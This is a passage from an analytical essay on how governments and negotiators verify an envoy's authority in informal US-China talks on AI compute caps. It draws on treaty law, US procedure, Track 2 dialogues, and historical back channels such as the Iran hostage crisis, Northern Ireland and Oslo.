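A state can also confirm an unauthorised act by its conduct, for instance by invoking the treaty or otherwise treating the signature as effective. The rule therefore protects a state from commitments its envoys make without authority, but lets it adopt any it finds useful. If Beijing liked the Singapore text, it could adopt it whether or not it had sent the researcher. Until it did so, the Americans would have no legal claim against it.

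A state can confirm an act quickly, even after calling it private. In late June 1931 some Norwegian hunters raised their flag in Eastern Greenland, which Denmark regarded as its own, and announced that they had occupied the area for the king of Norway. When Denmark asked, Norway's foreign minister answered on 1 July that it was "an entirely private act" and would not influence policy. On 10 July Norway officially confirmed the occupation by royal resolution. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1933), the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, recounts the episode in its judgment on the dispute. The rules on treaties don't cover a seizure of land like this one, but the episode shows that a government's statement that someone acted privately may be reversed within days.

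### Rules and instructions the other side cannot see

An envoy with valid papers may still breach their own state's law on who may conclude treaties. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state cannot use such a breach to escape the treaty unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

Lawyers had disagreed about this for decades. One school held that a treaty made in breach of a state's constitution was void. The International Law Commission adopted that view in 1951, but came to see that it would oblige every government to study every other government's constitution or risk finding its treaties void. Constitutions are also hard for outsiders to apply. A clause may require parliament to approve treaties of "special importance", for example, while the government concludes many agreements without parliament's approval. A second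 school held that only a breach of well-known constitutional limits should make a treaty void, but nobody could reliably say which limits were well known.

The Commission took a third view, that a state may rely on the acts of a properly qualified representative. Arbitrators had upheld agreements on this basis in 1912 and 1924. States had sometimes invoked their constitutions to get out of treaties, but the Commission found no case in which the other side had accepted the argument. It observed that most of those states wanted to get out for quite different reasons. It made an exception for manifest breaches because a government that could see the breach could hardly claim to have relied on the signature.

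Article 47 applies similar reasoning to an envoy's instructions. If a government specifically restricts its representative's power to consent and the representative ignores the restriction, the government is still bound unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. Suppose Beijing gave an envoy full powers to sign a binding cap but privately ordered him to accept nothing below 2 × 10^27 operations. If he signed at 10^27, Beijing could not use the private order to escape the cap.

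This partly solves the problem of hidden instructions. Under treaty law, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer, a government that wants to benefit from limits on its envoy's authority has to disclose them. But this applies only to acts that finally bind the state. If a treaty needs ratification, as the Commission noted, the government can decline to ratify it when its envoy exceeded instructions by signing. A US-China treaty on AI would almost certainly need ratification.

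### A foreign minister's word

Some people can bind a state without a document proving their authority, or even a written agreement. Nils Claus Ihlen, Norway's foreign minister, did so in 1919. On 14 July, Denmark's minister in Norway told him that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen at the Paris peace conference, and was confident that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish sovereignty in Greenland. Ihlen said that the question would be examined. On 22 July he answered that Norway "would not make any difficulties" about Greenland. He wrote down both conversations himself.

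In 1921 Norway refused to confirm Ihlen's words in writing, because it had learned that Denmark meant to extend its trading monopoly to all of Greenland and shut out Norwegian hunters. Denmark stopped asking and said it would rely on the oral promise. Ten years later Norway occupied the coast, and Denmark went to court.

The Permanent Court of International Justice held, by twelve votes to two, that the occupation was unlawful. It found that Ihlen had bound Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty, although he had not recognised that sovereignty at that point. The judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply, given by a foreign minister on behalf of his government, at the request of another country's diplomatic representative and on a question within his province, binds his country. They also rejected Norway's argument that Ihlen would have refused had he known about the monopoly,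 because Norway could have foreseen the monopoly.

Even Judge Anzilotti, who dissented, thought the court should have begun by asking whether the 1919 conversation had produced a valid agreement. If it had, he thought the court should have looked first to that agreement for the rule to decide the case.

The Ihlen case supports one simple form of credential for informal talks on AI. If a foreign minister told an ambassador that the researcher in Singapore spoke for the government on training limits, the Americans would have good evidence of a mandate without any formal document. The case also shows the value of a written note, since both governments had records of what Ihlen said and the records agreed in substance. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi had all the authority they needed to make a binding oral promise about military AI, but there is no agreed account of their words and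 no evidence that they meant to create a legal obligation.

### Political commitments

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. A political commitment is a promise that a government intends to keep but does not accept as a legal duty, so a breach damages its reputation and others' trust in it but is not in itself unlawful. Readers cannot tell from a text's title which kind it is. The International Law Commission pointed out that an "agreed minute" or a "memorandum of understanding" can be a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had thought he was signing a political statement.

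Most international texts on AI have been political commitments. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, is not binding. Later understandings between the United States and China are not treaties either. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Because it is a treaty, an ordinary official would need a document like the Council of Europe's *Model of Full Powers of Signature* to sign it. The convention sets no cap on training compute, and China has not signed it.

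A political commitment does not require full powers, which weakens the case for demanding them. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 envoys have authority, and that none of the other 700 has papers. At a treaty signing, perhaps 285 of the 300 would bring full powers. Only 15 of the 715 envoys without papers, or 2 percent, would then have authority, so a lack of papers would be good reason to doubt an envoy. In informal talks, perhaps 6 of the 300 would bring written proof of authority. Of the 994 envoys without papers, 294 would have authority, so learning that the researcher had none should lower the Americans' estimate of the chance that the researcher has authority only from 30 percent to 29.6 percent.

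Formal credentials are harder to use in back channels, because a signed letter would destroy the leader's deniability. Requiring one would turn away genuine secret envoys as well as impostors. It might even favor the wrong people, because a government that only wants to look cooperative loses nothing by issuing a vague letter, while a leader taking a real political risk may refuse to sign anything. Signed digital credentials that only the recipient can check might ease the conflict between proof and deniability, but the leader would still have to be willing to issue them.

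Formal credentials therefore suit the end of a negotiation better than the beginning. The Singapore group could talk without them, and either government could require full powers, or a minister's assurance, before it held back any training run. Envoys can also sign subject to later confirmation by their governments.

### The American paper trail

The United States keeps internal records of its negotiators' mandates. The rules date from State Department Circular 175 of December 1955, and officials still call them the Circular 175 procedure. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) sets them out. An office that wants to negotiate a treaty or other significant agreement writes a memorandum asking the secretary of state, or an official with delegated power, for authority to negotiate, to conclude, or both. Government lawyers attach an analysis of the legal basis, and other departments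 with a substantial interest must clear the request.

Officials may not negotiate or hold exploratory discussions with another government's representatives until the secretary or the delegate approves in writing. During the talks, they may not present anything beyond their instructions as the American position. Authority to negotiate does not include authority to sign an agreement, or even to set a date for signing.

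The memorandum must also address some questions about ability to deliver: how the department will consult Congress, whether the agreement commits money outside the approved budget, and whether carrying it out would require a significant new regulation. A cap on training compute could well require such a regulation, which would bring in the White House budget office before anyone signed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) forbids any agency, with limited exceptions, to conclude an international agreement without first consulting the secretary of state. This rule would ordinarily apply to the Treasury, which now leads on AI.

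A Chinese negotiator cannot see any of this, but instead of asking "Do you have authority?" could ask whether the department has approved talks in writing, and whether the approval covers concluding an agreement or only negotiating one. An American official could answer without revealing a bargaining position. The negotiator could not verify the answer, but an official who lied would be contradicting a record in the department's files, which is riskier than exaggerating a conversation with a friend. If a secretary of state signed a binding agreement without the proper memorandum, the United States would probably still be bound, because Article 46 excuses only manifest violations of fundamental rules, and a breach of departmental procedure hardly qualifies.

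The procedure covers international agreements, so a purely political text on AI could bypass it. Congress has narrowed that gap by extending the Case Act, the 1972 law under which the executive reports its agreements to Congress, to certain non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* explains that the State Department must describe the legal authority behind each one and publish much of what it reports. A foreign government could later check whether the United States had recorded a text as its own. This would help confirm an American promise, but only after the talks, and it would not show what authority an envoy had while still exploring terms.

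### The Logan Act

Circular 175 governs officials, while the Logan Act of 1799 applies to private Americans such as the retired general. Congress passed the act after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to try to make peace between France and the United States. It makes it a crime for a US citizen, without the authority of the United States, to correspond or deal with a foreign government or its agents in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

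The risk of prosecution under the Logan Act is small, although the act's wording could cover some Track 2 meetings. The United States and China are in dispute over exports of AI chips, and a researcher whose institute reports to a ministry might count as an agent of the Chinese government. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. In 1964 a federal judge in New York described its constitutionality as doubtful.

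The act does not define the authority that would make a contact lawful. A written instruction would surely count, but it is much less clear whether encouragement from a friend on the National Security Council staff would. The act also does not help a foreign listener tell who has authority, because it punishes some people who act without it but gives no credential to those who have it.

It does give private Americans a reason to open a meeting by saying that they speak only for themselves. Someone who represents nobody has good reason to say this, and so does a secret envoy protecting a president's deniability, so the Chinese participants in Singapore would learn almost nothing from the general's disclaimer. They would learn more if he claimed to be negotiating for Washington, since he would be either authorised or reckless, and they could reasonably ask for written confirmation.

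## The case for talking without authority

Some people who run Track 2 talks would be glad that the general has no written confirmation to offer. They think informal talks are useful because nobody present can commit anyone. An envoy with authority to agree has to speak carefully, since the other side may hold the envoy's principal to anything said. A private citizen can propose a cap and withdraw it the next day without embarrassing a government.

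### What people can do without a mandate

R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in one such dialogue for seven years, argued in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" about the result. Each government can then take up an idea or walk away. Edelman added that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders for both.

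DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports an exchange that fits Sacks's point about candour. During a discussion of acceptable error rates in military AI, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 percent. The Americans asked whether he could really accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he asked whether the result would be one dead American. The former American official who told the story thought the participant might have been joking. The remark could easily have caused a diplomatic incident in an official session, but this dialogue continued.

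People also have less reason to mislead each other when they are not bargaining. A computer scientist explaining which abilities make a model dangerous has much less to gain from a false answer than an envoy hiding the lowest cap Beijing would accept. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) therefore recommend, in their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, that participants work on technical questions together and avoid treating the meeting as a negotiation. They expect Chinese participants, on average, to have closer links to their government than American participants do, which may limit what the Chinese side can say.

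If a proposal is easy to withdraw, its recipients need less evidence of authority. In the earlier example, a false offer would do so much harm that the Americans had to be 80 percent sure before acting. Suppose instead that they only take the Singapore text home for officials to study, which gains 1 if Beijing is interested and wastes effort worth 0.05 if it is not. They should do this whenever the chance that Beijing is interested is above about 5 percent (0.05 ÷ 1.05).

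The discussion does more harm if it reveals how large a cap Washington would accept. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumes that someone at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans. The official doesn't mind, because the Americans want to convey information and an intelligence report gets it to Beijing faster. That attitude is sensible when the Americans are explaining how to test weapons, but riskier when they are discussing their bargaining position.

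Unofficial talks can also give leaders political cover. A president whose party would attack him for proposing a cap could say that he was only responding to scientists from both countries. But contact with the scientists can be a political risk. Guest and colleagues recount that President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms, because it feared being attacked for dealing with "communist stooges". They warn that officials today might see an AI dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy.

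### How ideas reach officials

Participants who cannot commit a government can still talk to the people who run it. Before the American team left for the meeting in Thailand in May 2024, it discussed its plans with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and it was due to meet them again afterwards. The former official told DefenseScoop that people like Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The former official could only hope that the Chinese participants did something similar.

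In China, some senior scientists advise the leadership directly. Gao Wen, who wrote an early paper on catastrophic risks from AI, sits on several government advisory bodies and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes, however, that it was unclear at first whether such concerns were reaching government deliberations. According to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly that July about losing control of self-improving AI. A scientist with such access could pass on a foreign colleague's idea without a mandate from anyone. But the scientist could also have found the idea in a journal, so it is hard to credit any one meeting.

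Some groups publish their advice, as a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy did in October 2025 in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The participants urged the U.S. and Chinese governments to start talks on AI safety with a focus on compatible testing methods, to promote red lines through the United Nations and elsewhere, and to set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control that would include leading laboratories.

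Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that thirteen months later, at a meeting of the same National Committee, Bessent talked about testing advanced models. The overlap could reflect the recommendations' influence, but almost anyone would have put testing on a list of topics. The timing also suggests another cause, because the two presidents agreed to hold talks in May 2026, soon after Mythos had alarmed both governments. There is little sign that the recommendations persuaded either government to talk, though they may have helped officials who had to prepare an agenda quickly.

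### Beran, Shanahan and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Sarah Beran's account of the military talks most clearly links unofficial talks to an official result. China had suspended several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beran told KPBS that the Americans floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level at which contacts might resume and the topics they might cover. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the contacts.

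The ideas in this case came from a government, and people with authority negotiated the result. Beran's account is therefore good evidence that officials can use Track 2 talks to test a proposal, but weaker evidence that private experts can change policy with their own ideas. Her account is more reliable than most because she was the official responsible, although she is about to lead an organisation that runs Track 2 talks. The episode concerned military contacts in general, not AI.

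Shanahan told KPBS that the November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". He takes part in such dialogues, so he has an interest in their success, and he named no official who had used their work.

A published record supports part of his claim. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019, meeting in neutral countries with money from two private foundations. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the Chinese and American teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, the same principle on which the two presidents reached an understanding seven months later.

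It is harder to show that the leaders needed the experts' help. The United States had already announced a similar rule for its own nuclear forces in 2022, so the open question was whether China would do the same. The Tsinghua team's agreement could have shown Washington that China might, or helped persuade Beijing to do so. But the team might also have agreed because it already knew that the Chinese government had no objection. The order of events fits all three explanations. An internal Chinese document that used the experts' wording would help settle the matter.

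Another participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track 2 talks, because officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says informal dialogues laid groundwork for the official meeting that followed in Geneva.

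If so, the groundwork was limited. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Five years of unofficial talks may have helped bring officials together, but had not ensured that they agreed on what to discuss. Hass has also found progress in the dialogue uneven, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. He may well be right, but such a pattern makes the dialogue hard to evaluate, since its supporters can always describe a fruitless year as preparation.

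### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together well-known scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, to write joint statements. Their best-known statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. It proposed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, act to unduly increase their own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Its other red lines concerned cyberattacks and AI that deceives its creators.

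The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a statement by the organisers. The meeting shows that a group with no mandate could get a hearing from senior officials within a day of agreeing on a text. The enthusiasm is much weaker evidence, since only the organisers reported it and the officials gave nothing up by expressing it. They also didn't have to say when an increase in an AI system's power becomes undue, which a government would have to decide before it could enforce the rule.

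Later meetings filled some of the gaps. In Venice in September 2024, the group called for independent audits and research on checking safety claims in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on dangers from third parties. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the meeting's declaration warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and it asked governments to work together to prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse.

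More than two years after the Beijing statement, neither the United States nor China has announced that it will enforce the red lines. The National Committee's dialogue recommended AI red lines in 2025, so the idea had at least gained support in other unofficial talks. Supporters can fairly say that scientists' ideas often take many years to become policy. But a negotiator who needs to know what Beijing would accept now can learn little from the statements.

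### Do participants misjudge what governments can deliver?

People who don't have to carry out an agreement may misjudge what a government can carry out. The Singapore group could spend two days choosing between 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 operations without considering whether either government would let the other inspect its data centres. A serving official would probably think of this early, since colleagues at home would ask about it.

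Some evidence on this point comes from a poll that Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, conducted in 2026 while a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue from 1 to 5 for both feasibility (the chance that the dialogue would make meaningful progress) and value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) and others from news coverage. He described the poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit, and GovAI does not appear to have published a separate report on it.

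Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

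These results fit the objection, but thirteen people are too few to establish it. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by 0.29 points, possibly enough to lift a topic over the halfway mark. The agreement across topics is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people rated all twelve and one habitual optimist would raise every score. Kimmel found the panel through his own contacts and their referrals. The officials were all American, so the poll does not show how Chinese officials would judge the same topics.

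It is also unclear which group was right. People who join Track 2 talks presumably tend to believe in dialogue, while veterans of failed talks may have become too gloomy, or may be judging by conditions that Mythos has changed. The agreement at Shenzhen on military decisions is close to the nuclear topic that the former officials rated as feasible, but one result isn't enough to show who was right. A better test would be to record both groups' forecasts before several rounds of talks and compare them with what the governments then agreed.

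Negotiators with authority to agree can still misjudge what is feasible. In 2015 the United States and China agreed at the highest level not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but Kimmel calls the result short-lived and unenforceable. In 2023, after the United States found a Chinese spy balloon over its territory, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The officials who set up these arrangements had all the authority they needed, though private experts might have made the same mistakes.

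Kimmel is sceptical of proposals for a deal with China under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks that treaties are unlikely soon and that China may see such a deal as a hidden way to hold it back. The Singapore cap would face the same suspicion. The group could reduce the risk of misjudging that suspicion by showing the draft to former negotiators from both countries and asking which ministry would object first.

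### Saying honestly what one does not represent

A specific disclaimer is more informative than "I speak only for myself". The American diplomat in Singapore might say that nobody in government had asked for the trip, that he or she would describe the text to a friend on the National Security Council staff, and that this friend could not approve it. The Chinese researcher might say that the institute expects a written report on the meeting but has given no instructions about caps. The others could not check most of this immediately, but a speaker who lied would risk being found out.

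Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence some of them have over their own institutions. Otherwise, if a laboratory trains a model that its scientist argued against in Singapore, the other participants may conclude that the scientist deceived them.

Participants can also keep a government's position separate from their own. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams started a glossary of military AI terms, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than trying to negotiate shared ones. The Singapore group could similarly quote each government's public statements on AI limits in one part of its text and label everything else as the participants' own proposal.

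A document's label can also mislead readers about its authority. The National Committee's 2025 text is titled "Consensus Agreement" and lists the members of a Chinese "delegation", although former officials and private experts wrote it as advice to their governments. A hurried reader could mistake it for an agreement between the two countries. "Recommendations by participants in a personal capacity" would be a safer title, especially with a first line stating that neither government had approved the text.

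Specific disclaimers are a problem for anyone who is carrying a government's idea, as some participants were in Beran's account. If everyone else says that nobody sent them, that person must lie or arouse suspicion by staying silent. The group can avoid this by agreeing at the start that nobody will ask or say where an idea came from, so that silence reveals nothing. The Chatham House Rule, which many dialogues use, does not solve this problem, because it only stops participants from telling outsiders who said what.

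Under the stricter rule, the Americans could not tell whether an idea came from Beijing or from a professor. That would do little harm if both governments waited for official confirmation before acting, but governments do not always wait. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the White House mistook a Soviet intelligence officer's suggestions for an official offer.

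## The case for testing what an envoy can deliver

The White House might have avoided that mistake by asking the Soviet officer for something that only Moscow could arrange. The Americans in Singapore could similarly offer to take the 10^27 cap to Washington if the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman used a certain harmless phrase by the end of the following week. If the phrase appeared, the researcher would probably have reached someone who could influence the ministry's wording and who wanted the talks to continue.

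A test of control asks the envoy to bring about an observable act that only an authorised person could arrange, such as having a spokesman say a particular sentence at a press conference. People who favour these tests think conduct is better evidence of authority than documents. To pass, the envoy has to take the request to somebody with power, so a principal who knew nothing of the talks will either hear of them or fail to act. The principal also leaves no signed letter behind, and if the sentence is ordinary, reporters have no reason to ask why the spokesman chose it.

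### Challenge and response

A bank's computer can check a customer's card by sending it a new random number. The card combines the number with a secret key and returns a result that nobody without the key could work out. An eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the result, because the next number will be different. In a test of control, the negotiator's request takes the place of the random number, and the envoy's influence over the principal takes the place of the key. But influence comes in degrees, and what an impostor was asked to deliver might happen by luck, so a negotiator can never be as sure of the result as the bank is.

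The side that asks for an act as proof of authority must be able to see it directly, and the act should do no harm if the talks fail. It should require little of an authorised envoy's principal, since a genuine envoy might otherwise refuse, and it should be hard for an impostor to arrange. Few acts are both easy to grant and hard to fake. A ministry could easily change a word on its website, but a junior official could do the same as a favour to a friend posing as an envoy. Hardly any impostor could get a prisoner released, but a government is unlikely to free one just to prove an envoy's standing.

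An impostor is more likely to pass by luck if the request is vague. Suppose the Americans have three acts in mind, each with a 10 percent chance of happening in any month for unrelated reasons. If they would accept any of the three within a month, an impostor has a 27 percent chance of passing. Naming one act and one week cuts the chance to below 3 percent. The side that asks should also choose the act, because an envoy who chooses can pick something he already knows will happen.

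An envoy who fails a test may still have a mandate. A minister may, for example, want the talks to succeed but refuse to let foreigners edit a speech.

### Iranian envoys in 1980

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. During that time, several Iranians said they could help arrange a release. Foreign Minister Sadegh Ghotbzadeh told Richard Cottam, an American academic, that he was now "in control" of how Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, handled the crisis. Cottam took this to mean that Khomeini nodded when Ghotbzadeh put an idea to him, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from the time.

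President Jimmy Carter's administration went along with Ghotbzadeh's plan, under which the students would hand the hostages to the government, which would soon free them. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Carter Administration*, the plan came close to success at least twice, but Ghotbzadeh could not get Iran's feuding politicians to support it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared by the Iran Working Group* records that by late April 1980 he was telling Cottam that his position was "very bad". Nobody had doubted who he was, and Khomeini may well have encouraged him, but he could not carry out the plan.

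Other approaches were harder to judge. In July, Khomeini's nephew Reza Pasandideh told a Washington lawyer in Madrid that he was acting for Iran's president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, and that Khomeini knew. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie advised against exaggerating the importance of this approach but wanted to explore it. On 2 September Muskie counted four Iranian contacts within a few days. In *Memorandum for the Record by Director of Central Intelligence Turner*, Stansfield Turner doubted that anyone in Iran had enough power to settle the matter and thought that Khomeini did not want to decide.

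Sadegh Tabatabai, a former deputy prime minister and the brother-in-law of Khomeini's son, approached the West German government at about the same time. West German officials already knew him. The UMD Digital Archive's *Note regarding the Meeting between Minister of State Wischnewski with the Deputy* describes a conversation of about an hour and a half at the federal chancellery in October 1979, when he was the Iranian government's spokesman. His identity was therefore not in question, but his family tie, like Pasandideh's, did not prove that he had a mandate. Tabatabai indicated that Iran was ready to negotiate and gave terms, which the Germans passed to Washington.

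On 12 September Khomeini announced four conditions. He wanted the late shah's wealth, the release of Iran's frozen assets, an end to American claims against Iran, and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in Iranian affairs. The conditions closely matched Tabatabai's terms, and American officials took this as evidence that he spoke for Khomeini. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who worked on the crisis, recalls in ADST's oral history *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that the first hints of a break in the stalemate came through a German channel that month.

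The match would be weaker evidence if an outsider could have guessed the terms. Shortly before the speech, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament had told the press that the United States should apologise, unfreeze Iranian assets, stop harassing Iranian students and lift its sanctions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Anyone who read the newspapers would have predicted a demand for the frozen assets, but also one for an apology. Time reported that Khomeini, for the first time, did not mention an apology. The parliament's speaker, Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, demanded one a day later. So a forecast that left out the apology was much stronger evidence than one that merely included the assets.

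People who had only the speech could not be sure that the omission meant anything. Hershberg's *Lost in Translation*, in the Harvard Crimson, reports that the State Department called in four outside experts on 15 September to help interpret the omission. Some Iranian politicians had called it an accident. The experts thought it was a deliberate signal and recommended a quick, positive reply before hardliners could add conditions, but Hershberg reports that Washington did not send one. An official who had already heard similar terms through Bonn had much better grounds for agreeing with the experts.

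Tabatabai could have predicted the speech without having caused it. A relative who had overheard Khomeini discussing it could have made the same forecast without being told to negotiate. This doubt about Tabatabai's authority mattered less than usual, because Khomeini had now stated the terms himself and the Americans could rely on his words. It would have mattered more if Tabatabai had offered to soften one of the four conditions, because the speech didn't show that he could.

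The speech did not show how soon Iran could deliver, either. Iraq invaded ten days later, and Iran's parliament approved the conditions only on 2 November. Algeria then mediated the negotiations, in which ADST recounts that Iran demanded a deposit of $24 billion. The hostages left on 20 January 1981. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *11th-hour drama*, Iran could still claim that the United States had accepted its September conditions. Turner had been wrong to think Khomeini unwilling to set terms, but he had good reason to doubt that the Iranian system would act on them quickly.

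### A list of aircraft parts

That autumn, another Iranian offered to exchange the hostages for military supplies. He had been an agent in the sale of F-14 fighters to the shah, and he apparently represented Bani-Sadr. He approached Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer working for John Anderson's presidential campaign. Rogovin and the campaign's director of policy planning went to Harold Saunders, the assistant secretary of state handling the crisis. Saunders asked how they could be sure that the agent represented the people he claimed to speak for, and whether those people could free the hostages.

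When they pressed the agent for proof, he contacted Tehran and produced a long computer print-out of the parts Iran wanted, with numbers and specifications. The policy director, who told the story in the Los Angeles Times' *Offering Arms for Hostages*, thought that only the Iranian air force could have supplied such detail and that it "conclusively" settled the question of the agent's authority.

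That conclusion was too strong. Most of the parts were for F-4 and F-14 aircraft, and a man who had helped to sell F-14s to Iran could easily have had old friends in its air force. One of them might have supplied the list without asking the president. The print-out was good evidence that the agent had access to the air force, but it did not show that he could get the hostages released, because the air force was not holding them.

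The Iranians then offered to release Bruce Laingen, the senior American diplomat in Tehran, before any supplies arrived, which no impostor could have arranged. But Laingen was being held at the foreign ministry, apart from most of the other hostages, so his release would have been weaker evidence that the same people could free the rest. Washington would also have lost a vital channel inside Iran. The Carter administration seemed indifferent to the offer. In mid-October Carter approved his own proposal to make $150 million in aircraft parts and other equipment available, but Iran never acknowledged it. Nobody found out whether the people the agent represented could have delivered.

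### The Northern Ireland channel

Between 1990 and 1993 the British government communicated secretly with Martin McGuinness, a leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Pruitt (2008) recounts in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* that an intermediary connected McGuinness with British intelligence. Irish republicans had reason to ask whether ministers backed the messages or an intelligence officer was acting on his own.

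Republicans received some evidence in November 1990, when Peter Brooke, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, said in a speech that Britain had no selfish strategic or economic interest there. They had already received the text through the channel, so when Brooke delivered it they knew that their contact could reach people close to him.

The British side had chosen this demonstration itself, which made it less informative than an act the republicans had requested. An official who had only seen the draft could have leaked it and looked as well connected as one whom Brooke had told to send it. The republicans could have told the two apart by asking for a small change to the text, such as a new sentence, because only someone with influence over the speech could have arranged it.

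Republican leaders could also demonstrate control. Pruitt lists eight conciliatory statements and actions that the two sides made in turn, beginning in 1988 and ending with the peace talks of 1997. One of them was a three-day IRA ceasefire. A ceasefire is very hard for an impostor to arrange because many armed people have to obey it. The other side can see within days whether they do, and leaders give up little by calling a short one.

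The channel nevertheless produced a well-known dispute about a secret message. In February 1993 the British government received a message that it believed came from the IRA's leaders, saying that the conflict was over and that they needed British advice on how to end it. After a journalist exposed the channel that November, the government published the message, and McGuinness denied sending it. Accounts differ about who wrote it. Someone along the chain may have turned a general willingness to talk into a much larger concession. Pruitt warns that intermediaries can distort messages through wishful thinking about how flexible each side is.

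Even after testing a channel, a negotiator needs to test its most important messages. By 1993 the British government had good reason to believe that the channel reached McGuinness, but this didn't establish that he had approved the particular message it received. The government could have asked for a brief, unannounced halt to IRA operations in one named place, on dates it chose after receiving the message. An intermediary who had invented the message would have had to arrange the halt as well.

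The peace process continued after exposure closed this channel. John Hume, the leader of a moderate nationalist party, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, were carrying messages by other routes. Parallel routes also let a principal compare the intermediaries' reports, provided that the intermediaries do not rely on the same person.

### Oslo, Pretoria and Muscat

Israel used a third party to check an envoy in 1993, during its secret talks in Norway with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). PLO officials attended all twelve rounds, while Israel sent two university professors to the first five and government officials to the rest. Pruitt recounts that Israel asked Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, to find out whether the PLO's representative was accurately conveying the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat. The check did not depend on anyone in Norway, but Israel had to trust Mubarak's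 account of Arafat's views.

Israel could have tested the PLO's control over the official Palestinian delegation to the peace talks in Washington. The delegation had walked out after Israel deported 415 Hamas activists in December 1992, and it returned in April 1993 while the Oslo talks continued. Suppose the PLO's envoy had promised that the delegation would come back on a day Israel chose, or drop a demand that Israel named. If the delegation had then done so, that would have been good evidence that the PLO controlled it. The return by itself was weaker evidence, because other governments also wanted the Washington talks to resume.

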